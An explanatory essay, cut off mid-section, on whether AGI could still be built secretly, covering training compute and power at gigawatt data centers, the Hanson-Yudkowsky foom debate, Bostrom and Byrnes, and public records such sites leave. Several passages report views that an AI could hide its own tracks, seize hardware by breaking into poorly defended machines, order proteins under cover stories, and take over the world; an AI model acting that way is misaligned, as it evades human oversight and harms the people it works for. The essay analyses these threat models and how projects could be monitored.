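# Can AGI still be built in secret? The physical visibility of gigawatt training sites

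## What does training a frontier model physically require?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Early writers often expected a small team to build it somewhere hidden. Developers now train the most capable models at sites that draw as much electricity as a power station produces, which raises the question of whether anyone could still build AGI in secret.

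A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with the user's input. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. Computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, compare the model's guesses with the right answers, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same machines can do both, so a data center may be used for training one month and for serving customers the next. A training site is any data center, or group of adjacent buildings, that can carry out frontier training runs, even if it is also used for other work.

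### Counting the arithmetic

Nearly all the work of training a model is multiplication and addition. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is often confused with FLOP.

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of these operations side by side. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs, but Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts measure them by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match them. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centers, defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about two thousand trillion operations per second, using 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number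 takes up eight binary digits. That is half the number on Nvidia's data sheet, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity that, as far as Epoch knows, frontier training runs do not use.

Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents matters because raw counts are misleading. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes an Indiana site where Amazon runs chips for the AI company Anthropic. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were in use there, which Epoch counts as 300,000 H100-equivalents.

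### From the substation to the open air

Electricity reaches a training site over high-voltage lines or from generators on or beside the site. Engineers call on-site generation behind-the-meter power because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that houses Oracle's chips for OpenAI, to start on natural gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid later. Almost every large site eventually connects to the grid, so it has a substation nearby to lower the voltage. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, provide power when the main supply fails.

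Inside, the current goes to racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. An Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, and its processors use over 100 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses around 10 kilowatts. Builders pack the chips this tightly because the chips must constantly exchange data, which is faster over short distances.

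Practically every watt that goes into a chip comes out again as heat. A computer lifts nothing and stores next to no energy, so a hall that takes in 100 megawatts is also a 100-megawatt heater, and the operator has to remove the heat as fast as it appears. Air is a poor carrier at these densities. Instead a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, leaves the rack and gives up its heat to water, which flows out of the computer rooms. From there the heat usually takes one of two routes. With an evaporative cooling tower, a refrigeration machine moves the heat into a second loop of water, some of which evaporates in the tower and cools the rest. With an air-cooled chiller, large fans pull outside air straight over the refrigerator coils. (Pouring the hot water into a river would also work, but it can harm aquatic life, and US law regulates it.)

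Cooling towers give off water vapor and chillers give off hot air, so both have to stand outdoors or on the roof. Wall vents can't remove so much heat from so little floor space. Computing on this scale is hard to hide because an operator can enclose the racks but still has to release their heat outside.

Amazon is a partial exception, which matters because its New Carlisle site is among the largest. Like many Amazon data centers, New Carlisle cools directly with outside air and has no external cooling units. It still releases heat, but without the rows of fans that make other sites recognizable. Epoch AI expects this design to become less and less viable as the power in each rack increases. Even so, New Carlisle has reached about a gigawatt with it, spread over eighteen buildings with backup generators alongside.

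Descriptions of a site's size use two power figures. IT power is the capacity of the computers alone, meaning the chips, the servers around them and the network equipment. In Nvidia's recent systems, the AI chips account for a little under 60 percent of IT power. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. A site with 1,000 megawatts (MW) of IT power therefore needs a supply of roughly 1,200 to 1,400 MW. Epoch estimates that actual consumption, averaged over time, is typically 60–80 percent of capacity.

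### How long a training run takes

The length of a run follows from a short formula:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training work. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and because hardware fails during runs.

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. With an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the chips together deliver

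100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

and 5 × 10²⁶ divided by that is about 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days.

This figure is calculated, and xAI's actual schedule may have been quite different. The run would take 97 days at 30 percent utilization and 58 days at 50 percent. The number format matters more than utilization. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) rates xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips in Memphis, at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which works out to about half the 8-bit speed per chip. A run entirely in 16-bit would take nearly five months.

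Colossus had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI puts its IT power at that time at 139 MW. Running at full power for 73 days, its computers would use about 240,000 megawatt-hours, roughly what the city of Seattle consumes in ten days.

By the same formula, a small team with 1,000 H100s would need twenty years to complete a run of Grok 4's size. With a single server of eight, it would need about 2,500 years. To finish within a few months, a group would have to own or rent roughly 100,000 chips, unless it could reduce the total FLOP. Better algorithms do reduce the total needed for a given level of ability, and nobody knows how much AGI would require. So far, though, the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run as long as Grok 4's but two years later would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

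A developer can split a training run across several sites, but this adds network links that can fail. Epoch was far from sure, but its best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for about two years because individual sites were growing fast enough. Pilz and colleagues thought that power shortages might push companies to split their runs.

There seems to be no public estimate of training FLOP for the closed models released in 2026. The web page *Power & grid demand*, which draws on Epoch's data for 3,545 models, still ranks Grok 4 first by training FLOP, followed by GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. A newer model has quite possibly passed Grok 4, but outsiders have no figure to show it.

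### The largest sites in late 2026

The sites are much better documented than the training runs. In early September 2026 the largest known AI data center was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with about 946 MW of IT power. It is owned by xAI, listed in Epoch's newer tables as SpaceXAI. By November New Carlisle had more power, about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but Colossus 2 still had more computing capacity. The table gives Epoch AI's November figures for the four sites with the most power; the last column is calculated by division.

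| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |

New Carlisle leads on power but trails on computing because its Trainium2 chips need about 50 percent more electricity for the same arithmetic. Its 91 MW lead on power is also uncertain. Epoch infers the figures largely from satellite images and permits, and expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, a margin far larger than the lead. The last 127 MW at New Carlisle come from two buildings that Epoch assumed were running from 19 October, based on a rule of thumb for how long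 buildings take to start up once they have a roof. It is safer to say that two sites are at about a gigawatt and a third is not far behind.

Operators can divide a site among many jobs and customers. If Colossus 2 used all its chips for one training run, at the same 40 percent utilization, it would take less than a week to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In August 2024, the record was 237 MW, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. Epoch AI had found in June that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months over nearly the same period. Computing should grow faster than power, because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt. The exact pace of computing growth is uncertain. In *The record for computing capacity in a single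 data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) fitted the trend to only ten past record-holders. When he varied the data within their likely errors, the estimates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and early 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their power needs about every year.

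Larger sites are already under construction. Epoch projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,531 MW in 2027 and that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028, though developers sometimes delay or scale back such plans.

Building on this scale takes land and people as well as power. Stargate Abilene covers 875 acres, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and was expected to take about two years to build. Construction can be faster, as xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days.

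Training sites also require a lot of capital. Epoch AI estimates about $38 billion for each gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. It applies the same rate to every site, regardless of the chips used or any discount the buyer negotiated, so the figure for any single site is rough. The estimate covers the capital a site requires by the time it starts up, some of which the owner may still owe. On this basis, New Carlisle comes to $39.3 billion, and the 139 MW in the 73-day example would come to about $5 billion.

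## Who expected AGI to be built in secret by a small team, and why?

The best-known early picture of where AGI would come from is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement". Yudkowsky worked on AI at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 he spent several weeks arguing on a blog with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The two debated again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street, where Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to imagine AGI this way and admitted taking the phrase from someone he didn't name. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both exchanges.

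Yudkowsky imagined a programming team much like the hopeful AGI projects of the day. The team finds some deep new insights, combines them with what other scientists have published, works in its basement for a while, and comes out with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He gave no headcount, but the team he described clearly did not need thousands of construction workers.

This picture combines three claims that are easier to judge separately. A project is small if it needs few people and little equipment. It is secret if outsiders don't know what it is doing, and sudden if its AI goes from unremarkable to overwhelming before anyone can respond. A project can have one of these traits without the others. The Manhattan Project was secret but enormous. Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer often mentioned in the debate, worked openly with a small team, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse,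 video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

Nobody in these debates set out the case for the basement as a numbered list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Intelligence depends on a few insights, so a handful of clever people could find the missing ones.
2. Existing computers are fast enough.
3. An AI that can improve itself will do so quickly, and the gains will stay with the project that built it.
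4. Whoever is ahead has reason to hide.

If a few insights and ordinary computers are enough, the project can be small. Fast local growth would make the arrival of AGI sudden, and would also make secrecy easier because the team would have to keep quiet for less time. Yudkowsky held all four premises. Other writers discussed here held fewer, and Hanson mainly disputed the premises about insights and local growth.

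### Ten insights or thousands

In 2011 Yudkowsky put the number of missing insights at about ten: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He meant insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about cause and effect. He arrived at ten by looking through a standard encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging how much it explained and how much it left open, and he conceded that this was closer to intuition than to measurement.

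Yudkowsky also argued from biology that the brain's design has to be fairly compact. The human genome has about thirty thousand genes for the whole body, and he thought at least 90 percent of its 750 megabytes was junk. He considered the brain's design less complicated than Windows Vista. The genome does limit how much design a child can be born with, but not what the child learns afterwards, which Hanson thought was the source of most of a mind's power.

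Hanson called this content, as opposed to architecture. He compared a mind to New York, which is a good city because of thousands of particular things in it. If someone laid out a better street plan in the desert, few people would move there. He said research on innovation supported this view. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient through a long series of small improvements.

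Hanson's best example against the idea of a small team building AGI in a basement was Engelbart's team. It understood before almost anyone what computers could do for the people who design computers, and it spent years building tools to help it build better tools. It then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because useful tools require "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". He also calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to overtake the world.

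Hanson and Yudkowsky each cited the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's programs as evidence for his own view. Eurisko, which could modify itself, improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and Hanson agreed. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc hadn't taken off after fifteen years either, and Hanson answered that nobody had ever known how many facts would be enough. Two stalled programs are weak evidence for either view, but the disagreement matters a great deal for secrecy. A team that needs only ten ideas can develop them in secret, but one that needs thousands of small improvements has to trade with the rest of the industry or somehow reproduce the industry's work alone.

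### A desktop computer or a chip factory

In a December 2008 comment, Yudkowsky suspected that a mind about as formidable as a human's would fit on an ordinary desktop computer, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". The basement project he imagined could have used more hardware than that. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had calculated in 1988 that matching the brain would take a supercomputer. Yudkowsky thought this estimate was too high, because evolution designs badly and neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. He called his own figure "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

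Yudkowsky's estimate is for running a mind. He gave no separate estimate for training, and on his view the computing power it required hardly mattered. He expected programmers who understood intelligence to write most of the important parts. A well-designed AI would then learn more than a human from less data, at first from a small group of programmer-teachers and later from material in electronic form. He thought little of the proposal to raise venture capital, buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best neural networks on it, which is roughly how developers later built frontier models. He listed it among ways to avoid understanding intelligence, and compared this way of thinking to hitting the problem with a really big rock.

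If Yudkowsky was right that a desktop computer is enough for AGI, satellite observers would have nothing to look for. A desktop computer gives off a few hundred watts of heat, about as much as a few people sitting in a room.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had made the general point about equipment eight years earlier in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs had usually required large-scale work. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, so individuals and small groups could use them to do enormous damage. He didn't describe a hidden AGI project, but his argument gives a reason to think a small team could build AGI, possibly in secret. That reason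 doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's ten insights or on an AI that takes off within weeks. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, and he thought it would be difficult, though not impossible, to verify that they had.

Even a small, secret team would need computers, though, and the chips for them come from large factories. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* describes the factories that produce advanced chips. Fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty manufacturers had been able to produce the 130-nanometer generation of chips, but only five could produce the 22- and 20-nanometer generation. Fab 15, a plant in Taiwan belonging to the chipmaker TSMC, had an estimated cost of more than $9 billion. Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona required 24,000 tons of steel reinforcing bar and a crane that arrived in about 250 truckloads. One factory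 drew 55–65 megawatts, which was a lot at the time. The computers at Colossus 2 alone can now draw about fifteen times as much.

Gwern concluded that governments could slow progress in computing by regulating these chip factories or, in the extreme case, destroying them. He rejected the objection that chipmakers would move to many small plants, because chips are much cheaper to make in bulk. Small plants would raise prices and slow progress, which is the regulator's goal.

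Gwern made clear that he only partly disagreed with the view that a small team could build AGI in secret. His argument was about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. The estimates he cited for this ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, so a supercomputer might reach the lowest by 2019 and the highest in 2111. He granted that AGI written from scratch might need far less computing power if programmers found algorithms that evolution had missed. In that case, slower chips would make AGI written from scratch more likely to arrive before emulation. A regulator who followed Gwern's plan could hold back emulation, which is easy to see, while a team with good ideas and a few shop-bought computers carried on.

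### How fast, and how local

Yudkowsky and Hanson called a sudden rise in an AI's abilities "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes a definition in which "fast" means "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". An AI that rewrites its own code gets better at rewriting it. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, which does very little until someone adds enough to start a chain reaction. The AI could also get more hardware quickly, by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended machines, so a project might start small and then grow.

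Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument would still hold if the foom took two years rather than weeks. A chip running at two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁷ in two years. Hanson soon pointed out that secrecy is much harder to keep for two years than for a week.

The growth also had to be local, with one project keeping the gains. Yudkowsky based this on AI research as it looked in 2008, when projects wrote their own code and borrowed little from one another. Their programs were so different that improving one didn't help the others. He compared them to species, which don't exchange genes with one another. Hanson imagined a more ordinary industry, in which many developers work to common standards and sell each other parts. The whole sector might then grow very fast without any one firm pulling far ahead. He pointed out that Edinburgh had gained something from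 being early to the Industrial Revolution but hadn't taken over the world, and that about half of the spread of farming came from local people copying their neighbors.

In reply to an audience question at Jane Street, they did agree that, all else being equal, a faster rise from below human ability to well above it would make a local takeover more likely.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had predicted a sudden change long before either of them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, followed by a runaway that might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He expected computers to keep improving, and his forecast relied little on small teams or existing hardware. One of his routes was for a large computer network to "wake up" along with its users, and nobody could keep a network like that secret. He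 also argued that bans would fail because automation brings such an advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project that reached strong superintelligence months before its rivals could gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. He thought the leading project might get one even without a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was more doubtful in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post by Katja Grace. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose 1,000-fold, and would have only a modest fraction of the world's output after a 10,000-fold rise. He thought such a team could win only through a rapid jump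 that others didn't expect. He considered such a jump unlikely but worth thinking about, and saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without it.

A small project can build something remarkable without a foom (a sudden jump in AI capability through self-improvement), but it probably can't get far ahead of everyone else and stay there.

### Reasons to hide, and ways of noticing

Hanson thought a small team was unlikely to build AGI in a basement, but he gave the best reason for such a team to work in secret. He wrote that most people would treat a plan to build a world-conquering AI as an act of war if they believed it could succeed, however kind the AI's values. He added that if most AI researchers shared Yudkowsky's fears, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

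Yudkowsky had a different motive. He thought a careful group with a large lead was somewhat more likely to bring about a good outcome than many evenly matched groups. He was serious about secrecy, and said at Jane Street that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. When someone asked whether the team in the basement would release nothing until it had the thing that takes over the world, he said yes, and got a laugh by adding that the basement would have no windows.

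Hanson expected such a secret to leak, because employees change jobs and go to conferences, and a firm that sets up in Silicon Valley more or less accepts losing some secrets in return for learning other firms' secrets. Yudkowsky replied that anyone willing to spend more money can keep secrets, and gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) as an example. The NSA isn't a very good example for a small team in a basement, because it hides what goes on inside a known building rather than the building's existence. It also has a large budget and the law on its side.

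Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about timing in 2008. Hanson pointed out that if a foom took two years and outsiders noticed the AI after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". He also expected the AI to help keep itself secret. Hanson thought an AI would find it hard to build up its physical equipment unnoticed unless it could manufacture everything locally. Yudkowsky believed it could order proteins by mail from ordinary laboratories and invent a cover story for each order. An AI this clever might well hide its own tracks, but the people building it would have to keep the project secret until it existed.

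Bostrom also explained how a project might avoid leaks. Human projects struggle to keep trade secrets because their staff have interests of their own, whereas the parts of an AI need not have any goals that the whole system lacks. This too helps only late in the project, when the AI is doing most of the work.

Of these writers, Bostrom examined most closely whether a government would notice such a project. He left open whether the team would be small. He thought an AI made of many parts that each need careful tuning would probably take a large project, while a simple design based on a few principles might be within reach of a small group or even one person. A small group would be more likely to succeed if earlier researchers had published most of what it needed. Bostrom also expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to success, which would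 give its owners another reason to keep it secret.

Bostrom thought a government's ability to monitor work on superintelligence depended on the route. Brain emulation would need a lot of equipment and many kinds of specialist, and its progress would probably be gradual enough for outsiders to follow. AI research needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper, so he suggested watching the researchers. Most people able to do the work would have degrees, papers, conference talks and colleagues, and an agency that only wanted to follow the leading project could concentrate on the few with the most resources. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were trying, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. Even an agency that did try would struggle with a team that had planned from the start to stay hidden. The team could pass for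 an ordinary software company unless inspectors read its code closely, which takes so many skilled people that they could check only a few suspects.

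## Why did the expected basement project become a gigawatt site?

In 2012 a basement still had enough power for the most important training run of the year. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, learned from 1.2 million photographs in five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a history of training computation, puts the total computation at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlexNet was a neural network, a type of program that researchers had worked on for decades. Using graphics cards let its designers make it much larger than earlier networks and still finish training within a week.

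Five years later AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, took about 300,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, later that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times AlexNet's total. The estimates for recent models are rough because their developers publish few details, but even a tenfold error would be small compared with the growth since AlexNet.

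### Why developers kept buying chips

Bigger training runs produced better models, and developers could roughly predict how much better. OpenAI wrote that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", though it added that huge runs sometimes only expose the flaws in a method.

A model's scores on standard tests track its training computation closely enough that Epoch AI uses them to estimate the computation when a developer reveals nothing about a training run. On models whose true figure was available, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is crude and only works for models trained about equally efficiently.

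Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment bought more computing, which produced better models that attracted users and further investment. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips that drew 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, 300 megawatts and an estimated $7 billion of hardware. About half of the growth in computing performance came from faster chips, and the rest came from buying more chips.

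A single training run still doesn't account for the size of a gigawatt site. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems could consistently compute about ten times as fast as the largest known runs required. Developers use the rest to serve customers and run experiments. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site of late 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month. Companies use much of this capacity to test training methods before committing to a long run.

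Using more computation than a rival doesn't guarantee a better model. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers suspect that xAI's training methods lagged behind its rivals'.

### Ten chips in a basement

Based on Epoch AI's figures, an H100 at full load needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including the other computer hardware, cooling and electrical losses. Ten of them in a home basement would need 17 kilowatts, about fourteen times what an average American household uses. Some house connections couldn't carry that, and the basement would have to get rid of as much heat as eleven electric space heaters give off.

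By the training-time formula, again at 40 percent utilization, the ten chips would need about 2,000 years for a run of Grok 4's size, or 4,000 years in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's separate estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours works out to 2,800 years on ten chips. Better wiring and twice as many chips would save about a thousand years, but the run would still be impractically long.

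The same ten chips could repeat AlexNet's training in about a minute and AlphaGo Zero's in seven months, but GPT-4's would take 84 years. So even with today's chips, a basement project could match the largest training runs only up to about 2017.

A basement project could still produce important ideas. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017, and OpenAI lists the paper that introduced it among important results that needed only modest computation. By the formula, the basement project could repeat that paper's training run in about a quarter of an hour. A small team could therefore discover the transformer, but it would lack the compute to learn what one does after 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training.

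### Scoring the forecasts

Yudkowsky did worst on hardware, since he had thought a desktop computer might be enough. Hanson wrote that AI successes come "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously", which is a fair description of AlexNet. The published comparison of their predictions clearly favors Hanson on this point. According to the comparison, even start-ups that now try to get by on little computing buy machines that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008. In a later paper reprinted with the debate, however, Yudkowsky said he couldn't rule out a large agency building AI on huge amounts of hardware.

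Readers of the comparison objected that Yudkowsky's figure was for running a mind, and that people now run language models on laptops. This is true, but those models are much weaker than the largest ones, and they don't go on learning as a person does. Another reader suggested that if someone sent a pile of H100s back to 2008, researchers might invent the transformer a little sooner, but that they might get further if they were sent the papers instead, using the computers they had or could build. The papers would surely have helped, but the calculation above suggests that the researchers would soon have wanted the chips as well.

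Neither man gave the basement project a budget, but the idea only makes sense if a small organization can pay for it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, at about $2 per hour for each H100 and excluding any failed experiments. A small team with that much money could rent the chips without owning a building, but it would then be a customer of a very large data center.

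The forecast about the number of people was partly wrong. Large companies now train frontier models, with the help of suppliers and construction crews. The technical paper for Google's PaLM 2 lists 18 people for the data alone. It is harder to say whether AI needed few insights or many. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as the result of a hundred or so small improvements, which fits Hanson's view. One objector answered that GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 by at most a couple of ideas and far more computation, and expected someone to reproduce GPT-4 before long with very simple code. On that view, Yudkowsky was right that AI needed few insights but underestimated the resources needed to use them.

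Hanson also got things wrong. He thought Cyc, the hand-built collection of facts, was promising, and he considered brain emulation slightly more likely to arrive first than hand-coded AI. Some readers doubted that his view allowed for one simple network trained on nearly everything. The comparison puts him a little ahead overall, which seems about right, and further ahead on equipment.

This evidence covers only how companies have built frontier models. Whether AGI could still be built in a basement depends on how far the computation needed for a given ability falls. Ten H100s could finish a training run like Grok 4's within a year only if the computation required fell about 2,000-fold. A new kind of AI might also need far less computation from the start.

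### Byrnes's defence of the basement

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI safety, argued in 2025 that the old picture of a basement project was roughly right and that the industry had taken a detour. He estimated that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think large language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach it. He thinks they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence, which developers make up for with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

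Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning method that starts out knowing nothing. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. That design changed little after humans and chimpanzees separated, yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what it does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method has yet to be discovered.

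He guesses that it would need only about one consumer gaming graphics card to run a human-level mind at human speed, and even to train one from scratch. Researchers in a hurry would probably use something like ten H100s, which he says nobody could realistically track. Training would take a thousandth or less of the computation that went into GPT-4. A thousandth is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s in a basement could complete in a month.

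Byrnes also expects the change to be sudden. A language model learns mostly by imitating human text, so it becomes useful early, but he thinks it is then limited by what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. Most of the work would be in reaching human level, with little more needed to go past it. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions estimated by forecasters who expect language models to get there. Going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if it happens within a single training run. His argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself. He thought the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away.

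If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method was known, and knowing the location of every giant data center would make a government only slightly safer. The project also wouldn't need to be secret, since he expects the early work to appear publicly in little-read papers about toy models.

### Would anyone have noticed it coming?

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes admits that such late discoveries are rare but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. A simple answer can also be very hard to find. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and nobody can tell from their failure whether the proof is long or short.

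These examples show that late discoveries happen, but they don't address a stronger objection that Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano. New methods rarely work fully at first, so researchers would have a half-working version before the full one. They could compensate for its flaws by running it faster, making it larger or using many copies. It should then be useful for something, bring in money and attract competitors well before it reached human level. Outsiders would see it coming, and developers would already be buying chips for it in bulk.

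Byrnes replies that gradual progress would require an obstacle that lets the AI do impressive things yet keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that a new method will now struggle to attract money or attention until it can do something language models can't.

Byrnes's second point is persuasive about attention, since a weak new method can easily look pointless next to a good chatbot. His argument about obstacles is less convincing. His inability to name an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists, and his main example, the brain, fits his argument poorly because simpler brains were useful to animals long before humans appeared. Language models also progressed from their beginnings in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 in steps that anyone could follow. Byrnes reasonably uses the same five years to show how fast a field can move.

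Byrnes's hardware estimate is also open to doubt. One reader pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each connection corresponds to a one-byte weight, the weights alone take up 100 terabytes, which is more than the combined memory of a thousand H100s. This is a rough comparison because nobody knows how many weights it takes to represent a connection. But Byrnes didn't defend his figure in the same essay, and much of his case against monitoring data centers depends on it.

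Other readers disputed the premise that language models will stall. Developers now also train them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models aren't necessarily limited to what humans have written down. Byrnes acknowledged that he could be wrong and expected to find out fairly soon.

Byrnes's own test for AGI is whether it can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. A language model that did this would refute his central premise. A new method that improved over several years, on ever larger clusters, would refute his forecast of a sudden arrival, even if he is right about the brain. Evidence for his view would include language models that stopped improving despite much larger training runs. Much stronger evidence would be an AI trained from scratch on a few chips, with no human text to imitate, that did intellectual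 work the largest models couldn't. The lack of such a result so far is only weak evidence against him, because he expects the method to look useless until shortly before it works.

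## What records does a gigawatt site leave before it runs?

Building a gigawatt site leaves far more records than training an AI on ten H100s in a basement, which would leave little more than a receipt and a high electricity bill. The site's developer has to buy land, find a power supply, get permission to pollute the air and raise tens of billions of dollars. Each step puts documents in someone else's files. In the United States many of those files are public, and the first can appear more than a year before the site reaches full size.

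xAI's Colossus 2 is a useful case because the company was in a hurry and tried to stay ahead of the paperwork. The computers are in Memphis, Tennessee. Most of their power comes from Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile to the south.

### Land and the grid

The first record is usually a land transfer, filed in the county's public records. It gives the location, the buyer and often the price. On 7 March 2025, several parcels on Tulane Road in Memphis passed to a company called CTC Properties for almost $80 million. The television station WREG reported that CTC was affiliated with xAI, and the local chamber of commerce announced xAI's purchase the same day as the transfer.

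A developer that builds on farmland usually needs the local government to rezone it, which involves public hearings and a site plan. xAI instead bought a warehouse of a million square feet, so it needed fewer local approvals.

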